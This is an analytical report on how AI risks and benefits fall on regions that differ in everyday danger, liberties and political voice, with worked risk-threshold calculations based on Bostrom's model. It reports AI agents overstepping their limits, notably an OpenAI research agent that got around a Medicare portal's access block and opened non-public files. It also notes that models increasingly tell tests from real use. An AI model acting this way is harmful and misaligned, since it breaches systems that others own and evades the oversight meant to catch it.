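# How AI risk falls on regions that differ in everyday danger, freedom and political voice

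## What is being distributed, and among whom

Frontier artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the most capable general-purpose systems currently available, comes from a small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, the main developer states. How fast these companies move, and how much safety work they do before releasing a system, affects people who live far away. Some of those people already face a high chance of early death. Some cannot vote, publish freely or leave their country. Few can influence the companies and governments making the decisions. This raises two questions. The first is whether people who face more danger or have fewer freedoms accept, or rationally should accept, a larger risk from AI than others do. The second is whether it is just to impose that risk on them, and whether it would be just to impose a delay instead, since AI that works well might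 save many of their lives.

### What could go wrong, and how likely it is

Loss of control is the danger that gets the most attention. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The mechanism is that people give a system a goal and the system reaches it in a way its makers did not intend. The more decisions people have handed over, the more damage this can do. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives a small example, far short of catastrophe, from the summer of 2026, when some 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, hacked into another company to solve a problem. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence from before December 2025,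 judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for full loss of control. They added that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so safety tests could fail to show when systems gain those capabilities.

Other dangers can arise without AI escaping human control. Criminals and states already use AI to find weaknesses in software. AI can also provide expert-level laboratory instructions relevant to biological and chemical weapons, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) suggests that systems close to human ability in all areas could raise the stakes between rival states enough to start a major war. A government with sufficiently capable AI might also make its rule permanent,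 since it would no longer need large numbers of people to cooperate in surveillance and policing. AI may also take over much office work, and Bengio and colleagues report that economists disagree about how far new jobs would make up for the lost ones.

Nobody has a reliable probability for the worst of these outcomes. The largest body of expert opinion comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Respondents put the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median a year earlier was 5%. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and analysed responses from 1,580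 people, and its researchers think that people working at the frontier companies are probably under-represented.

These numbers are uncertain. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main professional association for AI research, told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined to take part in an earlier round because he thought many of the questions assumed an existential-risk point of view. Participants in a forecasting tournament on existential risk put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, though extinction is a narrower outcome than the one in the survey. By contrast, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction above 10% within a decade. In an interview for International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton,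 who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called 10% over the same period "not an unreasonable estimate", but also said that nobody knows how to estimate it.

The figure of 10% now appears so often that it can look like a measurement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the survey's question, but warns that the models are probably echoing the published polls. Much of the agreement among people may have a similar origin. In later sections, the probability is therefore left open, and the arguments are worked through at different values.

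Estimates for lesser catastrophes look higher, but they cannot be compared directly with estimates for human extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to late 2030. If organisations and governments add no new safeguards, the panel gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic result, and gave dangerous AI capabilities 21.5%. "Catastrophic" here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to democracy or privacy on the scale of a civilisation. An industry can lose $100 billion in a bad year, so these percentages include outcomes far less severe than extinction.

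### Shared catastrophe and regional harm

When comparing regions, the reach of a harm matters more than its cause. A shared catastrophe, such as human extinction, affects every region at once, while the size of a regional harm depends on where people live. Bengio and colleagues note that AI risks may take different forms in different countries because adoption, infrastructure and institutions differ.

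A formula from hazard analysis, which Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, bring into the AI debate, makes the difference clearer: risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability. Suppose that criminals with an AI hacking tool attack the hospital networks of two countries, and that each network has a 10% chance of an attack in any year. In one country the hospitals have backups and trained staff, and one attack in a hundred shuts them down. In the other, one in four does. The yearly chance of a shutdown is 0.1% in the first country and 2.5% in the second. The hazard and the exposure are the same, and the whole twenty-five-fold gap comes from vulnerability. (The numbers are invented.)

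Extinction would kill everyone, so the chance of dying from it is the same in every country. People can still differ in how much they lose, because they differ in how many more years they would have had and how good those years would have been. Most of the argument that people in dangerous places have less to fear from AI depends on that difference. Many harms fall between extinction and harms confined to particular places. An engineered pandemic, for example, could reach every country and still kill a much larger share of people where there are few hospitals.

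The bioethicists Jecker and colleagues object to putting extinction at the centre of the debate about AI risk. They argue that it draws attention away from how fairly AI's present risks and benefits are spread, and that the people who raise the alarm, largely from the technology industry and the effective altruism movement, are too alike to speak for "all humanity". Their objection is a good reason not to neglect regional harms when considering extinction. It does not show that extinction is unlikely, and most of the people it would kill live outside the rich countries.

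### Danger, freedom and voice

People in different regions differ in three respects that matter here, and it is easy to assume that they go together.

Background risk is the danger of death or serious harm that people already face from causes other than advanced AI, such as disease, ageing, hunger, accidents, crime and war. Bostrom estimates that such causes kill about 170,000 people a day worldwide. Liberties are the civil and political freedoms people have where they live, such as speech, movement, fair trial and the vote. Political voice is a population's power to influence the decisions that expose it to risk, through its own state or directly. The vote is a liberty, but it gives people a voice on AI only if the government they elect can affect what AI companies do.

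Ghana and Qatar show that a country's wealth and safety are not a reliable guide to its political freedom. Ghana is poorer, and its people die considerably younger than people in Qatar, but they have voted a governing party out of office four times since 2000. Qatar is a wealthy monarchy where no election can change the government.

New Zealand and the United States are both rich and free, and New Zealanders live longer on average, but New Zealand has no frontier AI company. Although its citizens can replace their own government, they have almost no influence over the firms in California whose decisions affect them. China's government has a great deal of influence over frontier AI, but its citizens have few ways to influence the government.

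The gap between those who make decisions about AI and those who bear the consequences exists inside rich countries too. The experts Saeri and colleagues consulted judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks, but assigned most of the responsibility for addressing those risks to developers, governments and regulators. Saeri and colleagues call this a form of moral hazard, because those best placed to reduce a danger are not the ones most exposed to it.

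### Three claims that need separate support

The word "accept" causes a good deal of confusion in this debate. Someone who says that people in dangerous places accept more risk may have any of these in mind:

- People who live with more danger do in fact take on more added risk for a given benefit. This is a claim about behaviour and attitudes, which surveys and experiments can test.
- It would be rational for them to take on more. This depends on what they stand to gain and lose, and nobody has to have asked them.
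- Others may therefore expose them to more. This is a moral claim about the people who create the risk.

Testing the claim about behaviour requires separating risk tolerance, which is how much added risk someone will accept for a given benefit, from how likely they think the harm is. Two people might each accept up to a 5% chance of death in exchange for a cure for ageing. If one thinks AI has a 1% chance of killing everybody and the other thinks the chance is 20%, the first will want companies to go ahead and the second will want them to stop. A poll would record them as opposites, although their risk tolerance is identical. So a finding that people in one country are keener on AI does not by itself show that they are more willing to take risks.

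Bostrom argues that someone who lives badly now has less to lose and more to gain from successful AI, and so can reasonably run a greater risk of dying to get it. He also argues that the old and the sick have reason to want it sooner because they have less time to wait. He does not infer that people will behave accordingly. He notes that what people say they want may depart from their narrow self-interest because they hold different beliefs about the danger or care about their grandchildren. He does not present his analysis as a policy recommendation.

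His central analogy compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. A patient with severe heart disease may well be wise to have the operation, but in ordinary medicine the surgeon still has to ask. A surgeon who operated without asking, on the ground that a sensible patient would have agreed, would have wronged the patient even if the operation went well. Much more argument is therefore needed to get from the analogy to the moral claim, because nobody has asked the people of most countries about AI.

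The fact that people accept some risks does not settle whether others may impose more on them. A miner who takes a dangerous job for the pay has not agreed to let his neighbour store explosives beside his house. Those who favour caution face a similar problem. If some people would be rational to want AI sooner, then a delay chosen by healthier and richer people also deprives them of something without consulting them.

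### Countries A, B and C

Three imaginary countries keep the comparisons manageable.

| | Wealth | Liberties | Average years of life left | Political voice on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | Rich | Free | 45 | Some: it hosts the developers, and its voters choose who regulates them |
| Country B | Poor | Free | 35 | Little: its government answers to the people but has no hold over the developers |
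| Country C | Poor | Unfree | 35 | Least: its government does not answer to the people either |

Comparing A with B shows what changes when life is more dangerous, although the two also differ in wealth and political voice. Comparing B with C shows what changes when people lose liberties, with wealth and length of life held fixed. The table omits rich autocracies and developer states like China, but the report names them where an argument depends on them.

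The figures of 45 and 35 years left are illustrative. They fall on either side of Bostrom's world average of 40, which he gets by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding. If the yearly chance of dying stayed constant, it would be about 2.2% for someone with 45 years left and about 2.9% for someone with 35.

The ten-year gap in average years left is open to challenge because poor countries have younger populations. Life expectancy at birth in the richest countries can exceed that in the poorest by more than 25 years, but Bostrom holds that the difference in age narrows the gap in years left without closing it. His shortcut, which subtracts median age from life expectancy, can give the opposite result for particular countries. A poor country with a life expectancy of 63 and a median age of 19 would have 44 years left on average,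 while a rich, ageing country with a life expectancy of 83 and a median age of 47 would have 36. The shortcut even understates the poor country's figure, because life expectancy at birth includes the risk of dying in infancy, which adults have already survived. A reader who doubts the averages can take 45 and 35 as the years left to two people of the same age, one in each country. The arguments work in the same way, but they then concern individuals and don't justify assuming that the whole population of a poor country has less time to lose.

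### Prospects and outcomes

Arguments about whether a risk is fair often depend on when one judges it. One can judge a distribution ex ante, by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, or ex post, by what happens to each person in the end.

Suppose that Ada and Ben are trapped in a mine and the rescuers can save only one of them. They could toss a coin, or they could save Ben because he is easier to reach. The two methods are equivalent ex post, since one person lives and one dies either way. They differ ex ante, because the coin gives Ada an even chance of survival and the other method gives her none. Now suppose instead that the rescuers' only option is a risky manoeuvre that has an even chance of saving both and otherwise kills both. Ada and Ben each have the same chance of survival as they had with the coin, but now they will either both live or both die, so neither will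 end up worse off than the other.

Extinction resembles the manoeuvre. A regional harm resembles the coin toss when nobody can tell where it will strike, but it is closer to leaving Ada behind when everyone knows in advance which country has the unguarded hospitals.

The two ways of judging can also disagree about whether a gamble is worth taking. Suppose Ada and Ben have 40 years left each, and someone offers them a coin toss in which the winner gets 100 years and the loser dies at once. Each would get 50 years on average, ten more than they have now. If only expected years count, the toss is good for both. But afterwards one of them is dead and the other has 60 extra years. Bostrom's simplest calculation is also ex ante, comparing expected years of life with and without superintelligence. It assumes a failed launch kills everyone, so nobody gains from another person's death. That changes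 if the benefits of a successful launch reach country A but not country C.

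## Which regions would be hurt more, and which would gain

In a shared catastrophe, people in countries A, B and C would differ mainly in how much life they lose. If AI brings a 1% chance that everyone dies soon, someone in country A with 45 years left would lose 0.45 years of expected life, or about 164 days. Someone in B or C with 35 years left would lose 0.35 years, or about 128 days.

People in country A therefore have slightly more to lose, by an average of 36 days. Everyone loses the same share of their remaining years, so the loss varies more with age within a country than it does between countries. A 20-year-old in country B with 50 years left would lose about 183 days, while a 65-year-old in country A with 20 years left would lose 73.

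With regional harms, the chance of being hit varies too.

### The same hazard in different places

In the formula risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability, the last two terms depend more on the society than on the technology. Jones (2023), in *Beyond ‘Error and Terror’*, argues that research on global catastrophes has concentrated on individuals who cause harm by accident or on purpose, such as a scientist who lets a virus escape or a terrorist who builds one. She takes the three terms from Liu, Lauta and Maas. Vulnerability means the weaknesses in a society's political, economic and legal systems that make it more likely to succumb, and exposure means how much the hazard comes into contact with those weaknesses. On this account, people will misjudge how dangerous a hazard is if they leave out global inequality.

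Jones uses climate change to make her case. Between 1751 and 2017 the United States produced about 25% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions and the whole of Africa about 3%, yet poorer countries tend to suffer more from warming and have less money to adapt. By 2018 developing countries were spending an average of more than 10% of their revenue on debt repayments, which left less for flood defences and hospitals. Attempts to limit warming can hurt the same people. When fuel producers turned food crops into ethanol to cut emissions from transport, food prices rose for poor households.

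Jones says little about AI. One of her examples of a blunder is a superintelligence whose makers program it badly, and she names AI among the risks that still need research on global justice. AI differs from climate change, which harms hot countries most, many of them poor. Geography does not tie AI's harms to poor countries in that way, and the countries that use AI most could be the first to suffer from some of its failures. The point about debt still applies, since a government that has to pay its creditors first has less to spend on nurses and security engineers, whatever the hazard. The point about ethanol also applies, because delaying AI is a measure against risk whose costs could fall on people who did nothing to create the danger.

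Singh and Vale go much further in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, an essay for the AI Now Institute. They argue that vulnerability and exposure help determine what counts as an existential risk. In their view, people in poorer countries already face military, economic and environmental dangers from AI that are as large and as morally important as those feared from superintelligence. Their examples include autonomous weapons in Libya, chatbots that replace call-centre workers in the Philippines, and electronic waste that rich countries send abroad.

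These examples support the claim that AI's harms fall unevenly, but not that the harms are as large as extinction. A town that loses its main employer may suffer terribly for a generation, but its people and their children can recover, and after extinction nobody can. Singh and Vale could reply that some communities won't recover either. That may be true, but the essay doesn't estimate how many or how likely this is. The more modest version of their argument, that an event a rich country gets through in a bad month can be a catastrophe somewhere else, is much easier to defend.

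### Cyberattack

Most software contains flaws that nobody has found yet. When someone reports one, the maker issues an update (a patch), but attackers can still use the flaw against any organisation that hasn't installed it. Defence Connect's *AI is ‘rapidly transforming’ cyber security risk, Five Eyes agencies warn* reports that security agencies in the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) expect AI to leave organisations less time to patch. They also warn that attackers can readily exploit old systems that no longer receive updates.

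Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, has said that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a flaw after it was detected and now take about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. This average depends heavily on which flaws one counts, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

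Faster attacks can hurt both countries that patch quickly and countries that patch slowly, as an invented example shows. A government agency in country A installs patches 14 days after a flaw becomes public, and a hospital in country B takes 60 days. If attackers need 30 days to build a working attack, the agency is never in danger and the hospital is in danger for 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to ten hours, the agency is in danger for almost 14 days and the hospital for almost 60. The agency is no longer completely safe, but the hospital is still the easier target because it is in danger about four times as long.

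The defences are mostly ordinary. *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, tells organisations to look for weaknesses continuously, install patches quickly, replace or isolate old systems, and prepare for incidents. Organisations can do all this without advanced AI, but they need money and trained people, and poor countries have less of both.

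Early access to the strongest models could give rich countries a second advantage. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so the organisations that get it first can repair their systems before attackers have a comparable model. A developer that limits early access is likely to favour large software companies and friendly governments. Some of the protection would spread further, because a fix to a popular operating system also protects a clinic in Ghana, provided the clinic installs it. But such fixes would not protect a tax database that a local contractor wrote fifteen years ago and nobody else uses.

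Australia's government has played down the need for such access. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that the government has advised agencies they can stay protected without the most advanced models, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, if they follow the standard security rules. That advice is sensible for an organisation with enough staff to follow the rules. But a ministry with two technicians might gain more from a capable model than a well-staffed one would, because the model could do work its technicians don't have time for.

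### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government system, on the other side of the world from its developer. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal version without the usual safeguards, to research public medical spending. The agent visited several sites, including a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes the portal as an old system that gives researchers aggregated data. When the portal blocked access to some information, the agent got around the block and opened non-public files.

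The breach happened in the early hours of 19 June, Australian time (18 June in California), according to emails and text messages released by the government and set out in order in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The agent could run instructions on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

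OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, and the public on 24 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI for the delay and wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

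On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, some of it non-public, and had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It acted faster in the next Australian case, telling the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's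 *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted every recommendation of a rapid review. According to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*, it plans to make AI companies report such incidents immediately and open their models for evaluation. It also plans a regulator that can impose penalties and intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. HeadTopics reports that the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

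Australia is a rich democracy with a signals intelligence agency, an AI safety institute and a round-the-clock security centre, but none of them noticed the breach. Its resources did help afterwards. Staff could check OpenAI's account of the breach, shut the portal and get the company's security team on a call, and within a month a senior executive had flown in to answer questions. A poorer government might have had nobody to read the same email.

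This incident shows that an AI agent doing an ordinary research task can cause an incident in another country without anyone intending an attack, and that the victim may depend on the developer to learn of it. A single case with little damage can't show whether poor countries suffer more such incidents.

### Biological attack

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) make the best-known general case for concern in poorer countries in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. They define "highly capable AI" as systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, which they expected within five to ten years. Among other risks, they worry that such systems could guide people without expert training through designing a pathogen that spreads easily and resists treatment.

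The attacker's location is a poor guide to who would die, because an infectious disease crosses borders. The number of deaths in each country then depends on how soon laboratories detect the disease, how many beds and how much oxygen hospitals have, and who gets a vaccine first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a disease infects 30% of people in two countries of 10 million each. If hospitals in the first country keep deaths to 1% of those infected, and 3% die in the second, the first has 30,000 deaths and the second 90,000. If the disease were so lethal that treatment hardly helped, both countries would have similarly high death tolls.

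COVID-19 did not follow this pattern neatly. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Middle-income countries accounted for 81% of them, rich countries for 15%, and the poorest countries, with just under a tenth of the world's people, for only 4%. Weak death records make the last figure uncertain, but the poorest countries also had young populations, and COVID-19 killed mainly old people. The United States, which had ranked first in an international index of epidemic readiness, lost more than a million people.

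A country's death toll does not depend only on the strength of its health system. But the poorest countries cannot count on being spared again. Their young populations protected them from one virus, but the influenza of 1918 killed many young adults, and someone designing a pathogen would have no reason to spare the young.

### Work and income

The International Monetary Fund estimated in January 2024 that AI would affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, 40% in emerging economies and 26% in low-income countries. A job counts as affected if AI could do or assist with a large part of it, so the figures include both workers who could become more productive and workers who could lose their jobs.

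On these numbers, the poorest countries are least at risk from the first wave of automation, because more of their people farm, trade in markets or do other work by hand, but they also have less to gain. A later IMF working paper, *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), modelled AI's effect on growth and found it could be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Better preparation and access to the technology narrowed the gap in the model but probably would not close it.

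Abungu and colleagues think the danger to poorer countries will come through trade. Many of these countries grew by selling cheap labour, first in factories and then in telemarketing and computer services. If AI can do the service work, companies in rich countries may bring it home and automate it. Better robots could later let them do the same with factory work. Rich countries would lose jobs too, but their exports don't depend mainly on cheap labour.

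The same loss could also do more harm in a poorer country because its government may be unable to tax the people who gain from it. When an American company replaces its American call centre with software, the United States can tax the owners' gains to support the workers who lose their jobs. When the company replaces a call centre in Manila, the unemployed workers are in the Philippines, but the owners are in America and pay most of the tax on their profits there, so the Philippine government can collect little of that money to support the workers.

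This is a forecast about trade, and the size of the loss is very uncertain. Cheap AI could also help a small firm in Nairobi sell accounting or design abroad without hiring expensive specialists. That would offset some of the damage, though perhaps not for the workers who lose work.

Poorer countries also help to produce AI. Sahebi and Formosa (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, point out that low- and middle-income countries supply much of the industry's minerals and low-paid labour, yet their citizens may miss many of the benefits. The same complaint applies to other industries, as they acknowledge, but this contribution still makes it harder to treat the benefits of AI as a gift from rich countries to poor ones.

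### Medicine and who receives it

AI could help poorer countries most through medicine. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, and about 95% of these deaths are in Africa. If AI helped scientists develop a cheap vaccine that prevented nearly all of them, almost all the people it saved would be African. Treatments for dementia or ageing itself would at first do more for countries with many old people. It therefore matters which diseases researchers work on, as well as how fast they progress, and companies have a strong reason to choose diseases whose sufferers can pay.

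New treatments have often reached poor countries late. Combination drugs turned HIV into a manageable condition in rich countries from 1996, but most Africans who needed them waited another decade or more. By the end of 2021, a year after the first COVID-19 vaccinations, about three in four people in rich countries had received a dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. Patents can add to such delays. In solar technology, for example, Jones cites evidence that intellectual property rights have reduced imports into poorer countries.

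A treatment that arrives on time can still do less good in some regions than in others. Sahebi and Formosa use the capabilities approach, a theory of justice that the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed to assess what people can actually do and be with the resources they have. For example, a vaccine that has to stay frozen does little good in a village without reliable electricity, even if it is free.

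Unequal access can change which country gains more from AI. Suppose AI leads to treatments that add four years to the life of each recipient in country B and two years in country A, where people are healthier to begin with. If everyone received them, B would gain twice as much per person. Now suppose the access probability, the chance that the benefits reach a given population, is 30% in B and 90% in A. The expected gain is then 1.2 years per person in B and 1.8 in A. With A's access probability at 90%, B gains more only if its own exceeds 45%. So the claim that the people with the worst health have most to gain from AI holds only if they are likely enough to receive the benefits. The next section works out how access changes the risk worth taking.

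### War and trust in technology

Abungu and colleagues also argue that autonomous weapons could do more harm in Africa, Asia and the Middle East, where armed conflict is more common than elsewhere. In 2017 Africa alone had more than 50 conflicts between non-state armed groups. These weapons could make such wars deadlier, because a small group could attack on a larger scale and leaders would risk fewer of their own soldiers.

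Abungu and colleagues argue that armed groups in poor regions could get advanced weapons without having the computing power and expertise to build them. Foreign governments already supply drones to the sides they favour, smugglers can move equipment across borders, and buyers can adapt commercial products. Prices also fall over time, as they did for drones. The argument works well for weapons that resemble today's drones, but it is weaker for systems that depend on large data centres, because a supplier abroad could cut off access.

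They also think people in many poorer countries would be easier to manipulate. International surveys find more trust in AI in countries such as Brazil, India and South Africa than in rich countries, and less education may make false claims harder to spot. This inference is uncertain, because people may trust AI after finding it useful, and schooling protects against some kinds of misinformation better than others. The paper also warns that AI trained mostly on Western material could weaken other cultures and that AI could help repressive governments stay in power, a danger that a later section considers.

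Together these arguments give poorer countries good reasons of their own to pay attention to advanced AI, but they do not show that those countries would be worse off with it than without it. Abungu and colleagues do not estimate how likely the harms are, and they treat the economic gains mainly as something rich countries will capture.

### Does using less AI protect poorer countries?

The strongest evidence on the other side is that poor countries depend less on the systems AI could disrupt. A clinic with paper records can keep treating patients during a cyberattack that would paralyse a modern hospital. The experts Saeri and colleagues consulted judged information, finance and national security to be the sectors most vulnerable to AI risks, and the first two usually make up a larger share of a rich economy than of a poor one. In the hazard formula, a poor country may therefore have high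 vulnerability but low exposure. If its systems are five times as likely as a rich country's to fail under attack, but only a tenth as many can be attacked, it will have half as many failures.

A country with few computers per person can still be badly hurt by the failure of one network. In some African countries, much of the population pays for food and receives wages through one or two mobile-money networks, so the country could come to a halt if one failed.

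Low exposure may not last. Abungu and colleagues give the example of Myanmar, where less than 1% of people used the internet in 2011 and about 44% did by 2020. People gained access to information and new ways to earn a living, but hate speech also spread on social media and worsened ethnic violence before the country's institutions had learned to deal with the platforms. People need little more than a phone and a connection to use AI, so it could spread at least as fast. A government would find it hard to keep AI out until its defences were ready, because people can get round national blocks on foreign software.

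## Does a more dangerous life make a larger AI risk worth taking?

Whether a risk is worth taking depends on the gain as well as the harm. An operation that kills one patient in twenty is worth having for somebody who would otherwise die within the year, but not for a healthy person. People who live with a lot of everyday danger may be closer to the dying patient's position, and if so, a larger risk from AI could be reasonable for them.

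A person's risk threshold is the highest probability of catastrophe at which developing advanced AI still raises their expected years of life, adjusted for how good those years are. Someone with a threshold of 10% gains on average if the chance of catastrophe is 8% and loses if it is 12%.

### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom rejects the common comparison of superintelligence with Russian roulette, because a person who refuses to play roulette goes home safe, whereas everyone alive today will die of something. He compares it instead with surgery for heart disease. The patient runs a small risk every day without surgery and a large one on the day of the operation, but if it succeeds he gains many years in better health. He may do well to wait for a more skilful surgeon, provided his heart lasts that long.

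The argument takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist or will exist regardless of the decision. It therefore excludes the generations that extinction would prevent. Bostrom leaves an analysis that includes them for future work.

His simplest model offers two options, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. Call the probability of that x. Call a person's yearly chance of dying m0 without superintelligence and m1 after a successful launch, and the quality of a year of life q0 and q1. Someone whose yearly chance of dying stays at m has 1/m years left on average. Without a launch, then, the person can expect 1/m0 years of quality q0. With a launch they have a chance of 1 − x of getting 1/m1 years of quality q1. The launch is the better prospect if

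x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0)

For the world as a whole, Bostrom assumes people have 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. The second number comes from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is about 0.07% a year. People who kept that death rate for good would live another 1,400 years on average. If the quality of life stays the same, the threshold is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

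This means that a launch raises life expectancy in the model even when it will very probably kill everybody. That does not make a 97% risk acceptable, and Bostrom does not claim that it does. He then accounts for risk aversion, waiting and the differences between people, and says that even this fuller analysis does not by itself support any policy. The simple model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 97 people in every 100, which hardly anyone would accept so that the other three could live long lives. It also does not address whether anyone may run such a risk on behalf of people who have not agreed to it, which a later section discusses.

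### The size of the gain

People in country A have 45 years left on average, and people in country B have 35. If success gives everyone 1,400 years, the threshold is 96.8% in A and 97.5% in B. The extra danger in B raises it by less than one percentage point because both 35 and 45 are small compared with 1,400. Country C has the same threshold as B before we account for its different liberties, and the next section considers how those affect quality of life.

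Background risk matters more when there is less to gain. If success adds 20 years to each life, people in A would have 65 years and people in B would have 55. A's threshold is then 1 − 45/65, or 30.8%, and B's is 1 − 35/55, or 36.4%. So a more dangerous life makes a larger risk worth taking, by about 5.6 percentage points here. But cutting the gain from 1,400 years to 20 lowered both thresholds by more than 60 points. How much AI risk is worth taking therefore depends more on what AI would achieve than on which country a person lives in.

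More modest medical progress lowers the thresholds again. In the previous section's example, treatments add four years to each life in B and two in A. If everyone gets them, the threshold is 10.3% in B and 4.3% in A. B's is now more than twice as high, mainly because its people gain more from the treatments and partly because they have fewer years to lose.

Illness can affect the threshold more than a ten-year difference in life expectancy does. For a person in B whose untreated illness makes each year worth 70% of a healthy one, the threshold rises from 36.4% to 55.5% if AI cures the illness and adds 20 years.

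But outsiders can easily set that 70% too low. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. People asked to decide on the patients' behalf underestimated how much the patients wanted to keep their time. He uses the study to show that old people value further life, but it also gives people in rich countries a reason not to assume that poor or sick people have little to lose.

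The very high thresholds depend on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as a year of life now. Many people care less about later years simply because they are later. If someone discounts the future at 3% a year, a year of life a century from now is worth about a twentieth of a year now. The thresholds for a gain to 1,400 years then fall to 41.2% in A and 47.6% in B.

People may also value each additional year less as their lives get longer. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin toss that either doubles their remaining years or kills them at once, even though the toss leaves their life expectancy unchanged. To allow for this, he uses a curve from health economics in which the value of a life rises with its length to the power of 0.74. Someone whose preferences fit that curve would accept at most a 40% risk of death to double their remaining years. For a gain of 20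 years, the curve lowers the highest acceptable risk to 23.8% in A and 28.4% in B.

| If AI succeeds | Threshold in A | Threshold in B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has 1,400 years | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| The same, with future years discounted at 3% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Everyone gains 20 years | 30.8% | 36.4% |
| The same, with each extra year worth less | 23.8% | 28.4% |
| Four more years in B, two in A | 4.3% | 10.3% |

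B's threshold is higher in every row. Every row also assumes that the benefits reach everybody.

### If the benefits don't reach everyone

Bostrom notes that people in the country leading AI development might benefit more than others, but he leaves this outside the scope of his paper. This difference may be the most important thing to add when comparing regions.

Call the access probability a, the years left without AI L0 and the years left with its benefits L1. If the launch fails, the person dies. If it succeeds, they get L1 years with probability a and otherwise carry on with L0. The threshold becomes

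1 − L0/(L0 + a(L1 − L0))

If people in B have a 25% chance of access to a 20-year gain, a successful launch gives them only five years on average. This lowers their threshold from 36.4% to 12.5%, far below A's 30.8%. If A's access is certain, B's must be above about 78% (35 divided by 45) for B to have the higher threshold. People in B have 22% less to lose than people in A, so their threshold stays higher only if their average gain is less than 22% smaller.

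It is too generous to assume that everyone in A is certain to get access. If the probability of access is instead 90% in A and 30% in B, as in the previous section, the thresholds are 28.6% and 14.6%. An access gap this large seems possible, given how long Africans waited for HIV drugs and COVID-19 vaccines.

That record may be a poor guide to the future. A superintelligence that could cure ageing could presumably also make the cure very cheaply, and a cheap pill can reach more people than a vaccine that has to stay frozen. Access would then depend mostly on whether the technology's owners wanted to share it and whether governments let it in. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely that is, but even poor access has little effect on the threshold if the gain is big enough. At an access probability of 25%, B's threshold for a gain to 1,400 years is still 90.7%.

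The surgery analogy also leaves out unequal access to AI's benefits. A heart patient who risks death on the operating table is the same person who will enjoy the extra years if the surgery works. In B, everyone would bear the risk of extinction, but three-quarters of them might survive without receiving the benefits.

### Launching later

Companies could launch AI later, after more safety work. For most people, this is the real alternative to launching now, so a choice between now and never is artificial.

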